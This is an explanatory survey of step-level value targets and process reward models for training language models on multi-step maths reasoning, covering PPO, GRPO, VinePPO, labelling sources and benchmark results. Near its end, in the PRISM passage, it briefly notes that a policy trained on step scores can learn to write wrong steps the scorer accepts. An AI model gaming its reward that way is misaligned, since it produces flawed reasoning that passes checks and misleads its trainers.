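# Step-level value targets for robust multi-step reasoning in language models

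## Steps, rewards and values: the background

A step-level value target is a number that a language model, or a helper model beside it, learns to match at an intermediate point in a solution. Most often the number estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and on a hard mathematics problem they may write thousands of tokens before settling on an answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Usually the checker scores only the final answer. Researchers add step-level targets so that the training signal separates the parts of a solution that helped from the parts that hurt. They also hope this finer signal will make the model reason more reliably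 on problems unlike the ones it trained on. Most of their experiments use open models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Why long solutions break

A step is one unit of a written solution, such as a line of reasoning or a tool call (a request to an outside program such as a calculator), after which a reader could assess the solution so far. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The model therefore fails on about a third of such problems. At 95% accuracy per step, it fails on nearly two thirds.

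Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to a given level s. If the model's step accuracy is p, the answer is ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues used it only for intuition, and their experiment violated the first assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models, which had about 4 billion parameters each, were near-perfect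 on the first turn. But even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3's "thinking" versions, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before each answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

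Other evidence suggests instead that errors compound more slowly than the formula predicts. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of task length (measured by how long a human would need) fitted the results of AI agents on research-engineering tasks. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed the failure rate falling over the course of a task for every model in the data. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that reliability over long texts depends on a few decision points, while most tokens become easier to predict as the context grows. If so, 0.98²⁰ is wrong in detail, since a typical solution has a few dangerous steps and many safe ones, and it would be more useful to know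 which steps are which. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, reports an extreme case in which a model that is consistently wrong at a single step almost never finishes the task, even with a majority vote over many attempts, however competent it is at every other step.

Small failure rates at each step still compound over long tasks in newer models. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 command-line tasks from consecutive segments and counted a run as a success only if it passed every segment. None of the six current models they tried, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of the tasks. A pass rate of 88% per segment comes to 46% for a whole run of six segments.

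A model is robust if it still reasons correctly when the wording, numbers, distracting material, length or subject of a problem changes. A problem is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training problems in a stated respect, such as subject, difficulty, length or format.

### Reasoning as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning developed around games and robots, so its terms need some translation for language models. In the theory, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and at some point receives a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how these terms apply to language models. The state is the partial solution, which includes the problem and everything the model has written so far. The action is whatever the model writes next, strictly a single token, though a whole step can equally be treated as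 the action. The policy, the rule for choosing actions, is the language model itself. The new state is the old one with the latest step appended.

This last point makes text an unusually simple setting, because the only randomness comes from the model's own choices. Tool calls change this, because the model does not control what a web page or database returns. The written record may also omit things that affect the outcome, as Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field.

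The reward in most of this work is an outcome reward, R. It is zero at every step until the end, then 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of a partial solution s is the outcome reward to expect if the model carries on from there:

V(s) = E[R | s]

E stands for the average over all the ways the model might continue. Since R is either 1 or 0, the value is the probability of ending with the right answer. It depends on the model as well as the text, because a strong model may reach the right answer from a muddled half-solution when a weak one cannot. Value differs from step correctness, which is whether a step is true and follows from what precedes it, whatever happens afterwards.

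The advantage of a step measures how much better it is than the model's average choice at that point. In general it is the expected reward after taking the step minus the value of the partial solution before it. When only the end earns a reward and each step merely adds text, this reduces to a subtraction:

A = V(after) − V(before)

For the last step, V(after) is the outcome reward. If a tool's reply arrives between the points where the two values are taken, their difference reflects chance in the reply as well as the quality of the step.

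### A solution that goes wrong

In an invented example, a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It writes a four-step solution and answers 35, but the correct answer is 40. The model then finishes the problem eight times from the start and eight times from the end of each step, and the right answers are counted. Each of these completions is called a continuation, and sampling them is one of several ways to estimate the value at each point. The success rates are as follows.

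| Step | What the model writes | Success rate before | Success rate after | Advantage | Outcome-only credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the question | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0 | −4/8 |
| 2 | Plans to add the multiples of 2 and of 5, remove those counted twice, and subtract the result from 100 | 4/8 | 7/8 | +3/8 | −4/8 |
| 3 | Counts 50 multiples of 2, 20 of 5 and, wrongly, 5 of both, which makes 65 | 7/8 | 2/8 | −5/8 | −4/8 |
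| 4 | Subtracts 65 from 100 and answers 35 | 2/8 | 0 | −2/8 | −4/8 |

Step 1 is true but doesn't change the model's chance of answering correctly. Step 2 is a good idea and raises that chance from even to nearly certain. Step 3 contains the mistake, since there are 10 multiples of both. The subtraction in step 4 is correct, so a reader who checked only whether it followed from step 3 would accept it. But after step 3, two of eight continuations still caught the miscount and recovered, and step 4 removes that chance.

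The four advantages add up to −4/8. The value after each step is also the value before the next, so the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus the starting value, 0 − 4/8. The advantages therefore divide the total shortfall among the steps. Outcome-only training instead compares the final reward with what the model usually gets on this problem and applies the resulting −4/8 to every step, so it penalizes the good second step as much as the miscount.

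Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result. It gets harder as solutions get longer. Zhang puts a typical solution at around 500 tokens for primary-school word problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Agents that use tools run for as many as 100 turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a wrong tool call on the third turn causes an agent to fail its task, outcome-only training also penalises dozens of correct actions.

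### From credit to a better model

Credit affects the model through an update that goes by the name of the policy gradient. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, give it in this form:

g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ after partial solution sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that action more probable. This gradient is multiplied by the advantage, so a positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The update adds these changes over a solution and averages them over many solutions that the model wrote. When a step has many tokens, Kazemnejad and colleagues compute one advantage for the step and apply it to every token in the step.

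Outcome-only training can still work in the example because credit is averaged over many solutions. Of the solutions that begin with steps 1 and 2, seven in eight end correctly and receive a credit of 1 − 4/8, or +4/8. The eighth receives −4/8. The average credit for step 2 is therefore +3/8, which equals its advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, present the general result: subtracting a baseline (a reference level such as the usual reward on this problem) from the reward does not bias the gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action in question. They call uniform credit a "fundamental credit assignment failure", which is accurate for any single solution, although the errors average out over enough solutions. Training is still less efficient, because the model seldom writes the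 same second step twice and the credit for each instance is very noisy. Good step-level credit should reduce that noise, and the case for it depends on whether the reduction is worth the effort of obtaining the extra numbers.

Two algorithms dominate current practice, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization) to reuse each batch of samples for several updates without badly degrading the policy. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Once that ratio has moved more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, further movement no longer improves the objective. With this clipping, the average normalised score on seven simulated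 robotics tasks was 0.82, compared with −0.39 without it and 0 for an untrained random policy.

PPO normally assigns credit using a critic, a second model that learns alongside the policy to predict the value of partial solutions. In language work the critic is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer changed to produce one number. A setting between 0 and 1, λ, determines how PPO turns the critic's predictions into credit. At λ = 0, the credit for a step is the critic's value after the step minus its value before, so a perfect critic would give the four steps of the example their true advantages of 0, +3/8, −5/8 and −2/8. At λ = 1, the credit is the final reward minus the value before the step, and the same critic would give −4/8, −4/8, −7/8 and −2/8. The miscount gets the largest penalty, but the good second step is penalized too. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026),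 in *LE CRITIQUE*, use λ = 1 throughout because a bad critic then makes the updates noisier but does not bias them. Lower settings rely more on the critic's predictions, which can be poor. Using a critic therefore does not guarantee that each step receives its own advantage.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps PPO's clipping but removes the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method along with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two reasons for removing it. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a similar amount of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same problem, 64 in that paper, and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average from each score,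 divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the answer. If the solution in the example belongs to a group of eight with four right answers, its reward of 0 is 1/2 below the average. The standard deviation is also 1/2, so all four steps receive −1.

The division also results in a heavy penalty for a rare failure on an easy problem. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong, every token of the wrong answer receives a credit of about −2.6, including those in its sound steps, while each token of the right answers receives about +0.4. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

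*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness of uniform credit in a solution that goes wrong only in its last step. Measurements by Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that misplaced credit is common. On a sample of competition mathematics problems, most steps had little or no advantage, so uniform credit mostly changes the probability of text that made little or no difference. Yet GRPO and similar methods often do as well as PPO, and Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic now dominate. This may mean that credit for individual steps matters less than the theory implies. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who worked with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, favour the explanation that PPO's critics were so inaccurate that removing them did little harm, which leaves open how much accurate step values would help.

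## How a step is given a value

The value of a partial solution is an average over every way the model might continue, so nobody can compute it exactly. Instead, researchers label steps and train a critic, the policy or a process reward model (a model that scores individual steps) to match the labels. The labels come from people, sampled continuations, tree search, other language models and formal checkers. Some sources estimate the chance of success, while others judge whether a step is right. These two kinds of label often agree, so researchers can easily train on one and test on the other without noticing.

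### Human judgments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a primary-school word problem, its reference solution and a solution from a 70-billion-parameter model. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, if they found one. The researchers labelled the steps before it correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. They discarded about a fifth of the data, because some annotators disagreed too often with the others and some problems were ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The annotators' instructions defined a major mistake as a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The second condition concerns the solver's prospects rather than the step's truth, so these early labels already mixed correctness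 with something closer to value.

OpenAI did the same on a much larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH collection. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The labellers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a single path. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress. They marked all other steps negative, and in nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

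Most of the solutions the labellers saw had wrong final answers but high scores from the current process reward model, so the model had misjudged at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. It also meant that 73.1% of the labelled steps in the dataset are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the finished process reward model got 78.2% of 500 held-out problems right, more than either majority voting or a reward model trained on final answers.

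### Sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a second language model, which they call the completer. Their method needs a problem with a known answer and a solution split into steps. From the end of each step the completer writes N continuations, and a program checks how many of them, K, reach the known answer. The researchers turn this count into a label in one of two ways:

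soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, otherwise 0

With a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight continuations per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to primary-school problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

The soft label is a direct estimate of the value. The hard label records only whether at least one of the N continuations reached the correct answer, so it depends on N as well as on the value. If the true value is v, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ. For an unpromising partial solution with v = 0.1, that probability is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared their labels with 160 steps they had labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps at N = 4. As N grew, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft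 labels moved closer to the human ones.

The counting problem from the previous section shows how much the sources can differ on a single solution. The labels in the human column follow the PRM800K rules.

| Step | What the model writes | Human label | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the question | neutral | 4/8 | 1 |
| 2 | Plans the count | positive | 7/8 | 1 |
| 3 | Miscounts the multiples of both 2 and 5 | negative | 2/8 | 1 |
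| 4 | Subtracts correctly and answers 35 | none, since labelling has stopped | 0 | 0 |

Two continuations recovered from the miscount, so the hard labels place the error at step 4, even though the arithmetic there is correct. A process reward model trained on these labels would learn to accept the miscount and reject the subtraction.

A variant that needs no extra sampling labels every step with the final outcome of its solution. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model this way. The method estimates a step's value from a single continuation, which is very noisy for any one step, but a model trained on many solutions can average out the noise. They were surprised that the model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on, and warned that this might be peculiar to their dataset.

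### Where correctness and value part ways

A step can be true without helping to solve the problem. The restatement in step 1 has an advantage of zero, but a labeller who could only choose between correct and incorrect would have to call it correct. The neutral label in PRM800K exists partly for such steps. The labelling rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, has a similar "OK" class for steps that are correct but redundant, including remarks such as "Good job!".

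A wrong step may not affect the final answer if the solver corrects it later. Suppose a stronger model corrected the miscount seven times in eight. The value after step 3 would then be 7/8, the same as before it, and the advantage would be zero, even though 5 is still the wrong count. The values therefore can't be used to detect errors that the completer reliably corrects.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested process reward models on solutions that contained a faulty step but ended in the right answer. Averaged over four problem sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the fault in 3.8% of these solutions, while the same model trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

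A correct step may also lead to a solution that the model cannot finish. Suppose the model proposes to solve the counting problem by adding up μ(d) · 100/d over the divisors d of 10, where μ is the Möbius function. This correctly gives 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40. But a small model that gets the signs of μ wrong might fail in all eight continuations, and then both sampled labels would be 0. Under the *VersaPRM* rubric, the same step could get the top label, because the rubric accepts a logical approach even if it proves to be the wrong direction.

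Either answer can be right, depending on the aim. The low value is useful for training this particular model, which would do better on a simpler path, but misleading for finding errors in a proof. In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) explicitly choose value and define their target as the expected final reward, whether or not the latest line is correct. They work mainly on programming, where a computer can test a complete program but the correctness of a single line is often hard to judge.

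### Whose continuations?

A step's value depends on the model that completes the solution, so the choice of completer changes the labels. On primary-school problems, Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to human judgments of correctness, as did completers with better training data. A completer that had never seen the test problems did markedly worse. A strong completer can finish the Möbius calculation, so fewer correct steps receive a zero, but it also repairs more miscounts, so more wrong steps receive a one. The net effect was favourable in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

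That comparison does not show which completer is best for training a policy. The policy gradient uses the value under the policy itself, and a step that only a much stronger model can exploit has little value to the model that wrote it. The policy also changes during training, so labels based on earlier versions become outdated. Kazemnejad and colleagues avoid this in *VinePPO* by sampling fresh continuations from the current policy. Zhoubian and colleagues finish training the policy before pairing each value model with the policy that generated its data.

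### Tree search

Math-Shepherd throws its continuations away once it has counted the right answers. Tree search keeps them and reuses them. In standard Monte Carlo tree search the root is the problem and every other node is a partial solution. Each round starts at the root and moves down, choosing at each node a next step that has done well so far or that the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree the search adds a new step and estimates how it will turn out, either by finishing the solution or with a value model. It then passes the result back up and adds it to the running total of every node on the path. This last operation is the backup, and a node's value is its total W divided by its number of visits N:

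Q(s) = W(s) / N(s)

Each continuation contributes to the value of every step above it, so early steps collect many samples without needing separate continuations. Late steps may get only a few visits, so their values are noisier.

The average is also weighted by visits, so it can differ from the value under the policy. Suppose a partial solution has two possible next steps, one leading to success 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the policy chooses each half the time. The policy's value there is 0.5. A search that visits the better step 30 times and the worse one 10 times would on average record (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.65. This is the value of the policy combined with search, which is reasonable to use if the finished system will also search when it answers questions, but too high if the policy will work alone.

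Zhoubian and colleagues treat each line of text as a step and use search to refine the value targets over many rounds. They then train a value model to minimise the squared difference from those targets. They define value under a fixed policy, but search labels match that definition only to the extent that the search visits steps as often as the policy would choose them. They accept some extra noise in the targets because the value model will guide the same kind of search, and they report that it does this well.

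### Judge models and formal checkers

A judge is a language model that reads a solution and gives a verdict on each step. It needs no continuations and can work without a known answer. It judges correctness, or whatever else its instructions describe, and the quality of its verdicts varies with the question. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to judge solutions from a task in which a model searches documents to answer questions. The researchers labelled 50 of the same solutions by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps.

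They also compared the judge's labels with those of a frontier model, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. To label a reasoning step, the judge had to decide whether the thought added useful new information, which the researchers regard as inherently subjective. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, so the 0.12 figure is rough. But most steps in a mathematical solution are reasoning steps, so a vague instruction could do far more damage there.

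Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, extract a verdict without asking for one in words. They insert a plus sign after each step they suppose to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and read off the probabilities that the language model gives to these signs. The score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σₜ₍ₜ<ⱼ₎ log p⁺(t)

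where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after the step in question. If the solution has no error, only the plus terms remain. A plain judge would pick the position with the highest score. Gadetsky and colleagues instead score many solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and train a process reward model towards positions with a high joint score. The method uses no human labels and no known answers. It has a weakness, though, because a model shown the same label again and again comes to expect it, whatever the solutions contain. The researchers had to correct for this.

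Formal checkers can judge a step by proof instead of opinion when the step can be translated into formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logic problem into a separate inference and tests its validity with Z3, an automated logic solver. For primary-school word problems, a 7-billion-parameter language model first translates the steps into formal statements for Isabelle, a proof assistant. This translation is the weak point, because a checker can only confirm the statement it receives. A formal check also measures only correctness, so it would accept both the useless restatement and the Möbius formula that the model cannot use.

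*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses narrower checks, derived from the declared input and output types of a program's operations. These checks need no labels and catch every structural error. For the miscount, such a check could confirm that step 3 returns a whole number, but not that the number should be 10. The paper also notes that an agent's individual actions often aren't clearly right or wrong, so researchers have to estimate their value from later outcomes. Sampled values may therefore be the only labels available for agents.

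### What eight continuations can tell

A soft label from a handful of continuations is an estimate, and its error is easy to work out. If the true value is v and the n continuations are independent, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(v(1 − v)/n). An advantage is the difference between two such estimates. Their variances add, so its standard error is

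√( v₁(1 − v₁)/n + v₂(1 − v₂)/n )

with v₁ and v₂ the values before and after the step. The next table applies this to the counting problem, treating the observed success rates as the true ones.

| Step | Value after | Standard error | Advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | +0.38 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.63 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | none, as the answer is known | −0.25 | 0.15 |

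Only the miscount has an estimated advantage more than two standard errors from zero. The label is least reliable for the restatement, whose true advantage is zero. At a success rate of one half, two independent sets of eight continuations give the same number of successes only 20% of the time, so the label shows a false gain or loss the other 80%. This matters because Kazemnejad and colleagues measured little or no advantage for most steps. Errors in neighbouring steps are also linked. If chance makes the estimated value after step 1 too high, step 1 gets too much credit and step 2 gets too little, by the same amount.

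Large changes are much easier to detect than small ones. For step 2, where the success rate rises from 1/2 to 7/8, the estimated change has the right sign about 93% of the time with eight continuations at each point and 63% with two. In most of the other cases, the two estimates are equal. For a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, it takes nearly 200 continuations at each point for the change to equal two standard errors.

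Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FORKGRPO*, measured this error on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. LLaDA fills in masked positions in a text, although in their training it did so from left to right. At intermediate points of solutions to GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school maths problems, they sampled 32 continuations and used the value estimated from them as the reference. They then drew smaller subsets of these continuations and checked how often the change in value between neighbouring points had the same sign as in the reference.

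| Continuations | Same sign as reference | Average error of the value (rewards of −1 and +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.4% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 92.3% | 0.07 |
| 16 | 94.8% | 0.06 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that eight continuations are a good compromise, but their figures probably make small samples look more accurate than they are. The subsets come from the same 32 continuations as the reference, so some agreement is built in, and two changes of exactly zero also count as having the same sign. The rewards run from −1 to +1, so the errors are half as large on the 0 to 1 scale used here. On that scale, the average error with eight continuations is about 0.035, far below the roughly 0.14 expected at a success rate of one half, probably because the model was nearly certain to succeed or fail from most of these points.

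The error also falls threefold between four and eight continuations, while sampling theory predicts a factor of about 1.5, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. On easy problems, eight continuations seem enough to tell the direction of a large change. They are too few to rank steps with small effects, and harder problems with more uncertain outcomes would need more.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model to estimate how reliable its scores are, without changing the number of continuations. At each step, the model outputs an expected success rate μ and a concentration κ, which together define a probability distribution over the true success rate. The standard deviation of this distribution is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). At μ = 0.5, it is 0.29 for κ = 2 and 0.09 for κ = 30. The training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded, and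 the model learns to assign a high probability to the observed count. The second output, κ, lets the model represent uncertainty about the success rate. If the model output only a single success rate, training on the count would give the same gradient as ordinary training on the fraction, up to a constant factor.

The researchers tested this on vision-language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each process reward model selected one of 16 solutions to a visual mathematics problem, and the new version penalised solutions with many steps whose values were uncertain. It raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard process reward model trained on the same data, depending on the base model. This uncertainty accounts for noise in the labels but not for a mismatch between a step's value and its correctness, because a model can predict with high confidence that a solver will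 repair a wrong step.

### Which labels find errors

ProcessBench, the usual test of error detection, contains model-written solutions to problems from four datasets of rising difficulty (GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Each solution has a label that gives the position of its first wrong step or marks it as having none, and the model under test must predict that label. The model's score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that approves every solution scores zero. ProcessBench labels only the first error because the correctness of later steps becomes ambiguous.

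Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team at Alibaba, used it to compare sources of labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight continuations per step and once with a 72-billion-parameter judge. They trained one process reward model on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K. They also tested how well each model chose the best of eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy, counting only the final answer.

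| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Final answers right, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for locating errors, with less than a third of the data. The fairest comparison is between the judge and the continuations, since both were used to label the same solutions. The judge was better on average, although the continuations were better on the easiest set.

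On hard problems, the model trained on continuations often flagged errors where there were none. It recognised 91% of the flawless solutions on GSM8K but only 41% on OlympiadBench and 54% on Omni-MATH, where the judge-trained model recognised more than 95%. This pattern would arise if some correct steps led to paths that the completer could not finish. However, a model trained on the original Math-Shepherd data made the opposite mistake and approved nearly everything on the hard sets.

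The order reverses in the last column. The differences there are small, and none of the three models beats the 66.2% from a majority vote. But the reversal makes sense if each kind of label best predicts what it measures, which for continuations is the final answer. Zhang and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion that choosing by final answer rewards a process reward model for failing to penalize bad reasoning.

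They also found that models trained on continuations chose better when they used only the last step's score, while models trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum of the scores. The value after the last step already accounts for the earlier steps, so multiplying the values would count the same prospects several times.

Their own remedy was to combine the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. On the filtered data, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, as expected in a test of correctness. Stricter hard labels, which required at least two successful continuations out of eight, gave worse results, perhaps because even a correct step on a hard problem may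 succeed only once. The final models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, reached average F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3. In the same early-2025 comparison, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when used simply as a judge, so a judge that reasons at length may already have been a better source of labels than any in the table.

Gadetsky and colleagues' method uses no labels. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the four sets, which was 8.5 to 13.3 points above the same model used as a plain judge but below the best supervised models.

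An average score can hide a bias towards accepting or rejecting steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report separate accuracies for right and wrong steps on PRMBench, another benchmark of step errors. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model accepted 95.4% of the right steps but caught only 30.7% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepted 82.9% of the right steps and caught 58.2% of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this bias towards accepting steps to the balance of labels in the training data. When labelling stops at the first error, a solution that fails at its tenth step contributes nine positive labels and one negative, and ordinary training on such data teaches a model to approve steps that merely look plausible. The bias is common but not universal. GenPRM-7B, another model in the comparison, accepted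 only 52.3% of the right steps and caught 73.9% of the wrong ones.

PRISM trains a scoring model on pairs. Each pair gives one partial solution with a right and a wrong next step, and the model learns to score the right one higher. PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers raised the total to roughly 220,000 by taking steps from later in a solution and presenting them as wrong continuations of an earlier point. A step that states the root of an equation before the algebra that leads to it may be true, and may make a right answer almost certain, but it counts as wrong here because it does not follow from the steps written so far. The training cut the share of wrong steps that the model accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but a policy trained on such scores can still learn to write the wrong steps that the model accepts.

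## Estimating each step's credit by sampling continuations

The most direct way to assign credit to each step is to measure it during training. The current policy completes each partial solution several times, and training uses the success rates directly to compute the policy gradient, so no critic or process reward model has to learn the values. But the policy must generate a great deal of extra text, and most later methods try to reduce that amount.

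### How VinePPO works

Kazemnejad and colleagues posted VinePPO in 2024 and published it in 2025. VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with sampled continuations and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. The procedure has five stages.

1. The current policy writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps. On GSM8K each line is a step. On MATH the program also splits at punctuation and breaks up long steps at equals signs.
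2. The program returns to each partial solution by feeding its text back into the policy, which writes K continuations from there. The default is K = 9.
3. The estimated value, V̂(s), is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, as with Math-Shepherd's soft labels.
4. The estimated value after a step minus the estimated value before it is the step's advantage. After the last step, the solution's actual reward takes the place of the estimate.
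5. Every token in the step receives that advantage, and PPO's usual clipped update follows.

A 2015 reinforcement learning method had a "vine" variant that estimated values in the same way, but it needed an environment that could return to any intermediate state, and few can. Returning to an earlier state is easy with text because the policy can continue from any point given the text before it.

Nine continuations give a noisy estimate, but the noise does not bias the gradient. Averaged over all the continuations the policy might write, V̂(s) equals V(s), whether K is 1 or 100. For any given step, therefore,

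E[V̂(after) − V̂(before)] = V(after) − V(before) = A

The policy gradient multiplies this advantage by ∇ log π. Because the policy samples the continuations separately from the solution, the errors in the advantage estimate are unrelated to ∇ log π and cancel on average. The number of continuations from each state, K, changes only the amount of noise. For a step that leaves the success rate at one half, the typical error in the advantage is 0.71 with one continuation and 0.24 with nine. A critic's errors may not cancel, because it may consistently overrate the same kind of step. Sampling guarantees this cancellation only for the policy gradient itself, and VinePPO keeps PPO's clipping, which departs somewhat from that gradient.

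Kazemnejad and colleagues discard the continuations after counting the right answers, even though a ten-step solution needs 90 of them. The continuations are hard to reuse for training because each has only a final outcome and no values for its own steps. Training on that outcome alone would again give every step the same credit. Valuing the steps would take nine more continuations from each step, and these would lack step values too.

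In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, a model asked to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as one fraction took two routine, correct steps in a row, which received advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. They describe the steps as neither meaningfully wrong nor insightful, though the steps affect the chance of success. A single estimate can be noisy, so sampling error in the estimated value between the two steps could also explain these advantages.

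### What it gained

The experiments used two base models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and GSM8K. Each model was first fine-tuned on the worked solutions in the training set. Every method then trained on 64 solutions per problem, not counting VinePPO's continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, so the two methods differed only in how they estimated values.

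VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others. The lead over PPO was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. Accuracy rose as K, the number of continuations per point, went from 1 to 3 to 9, but even one continuation worked reasonably well.

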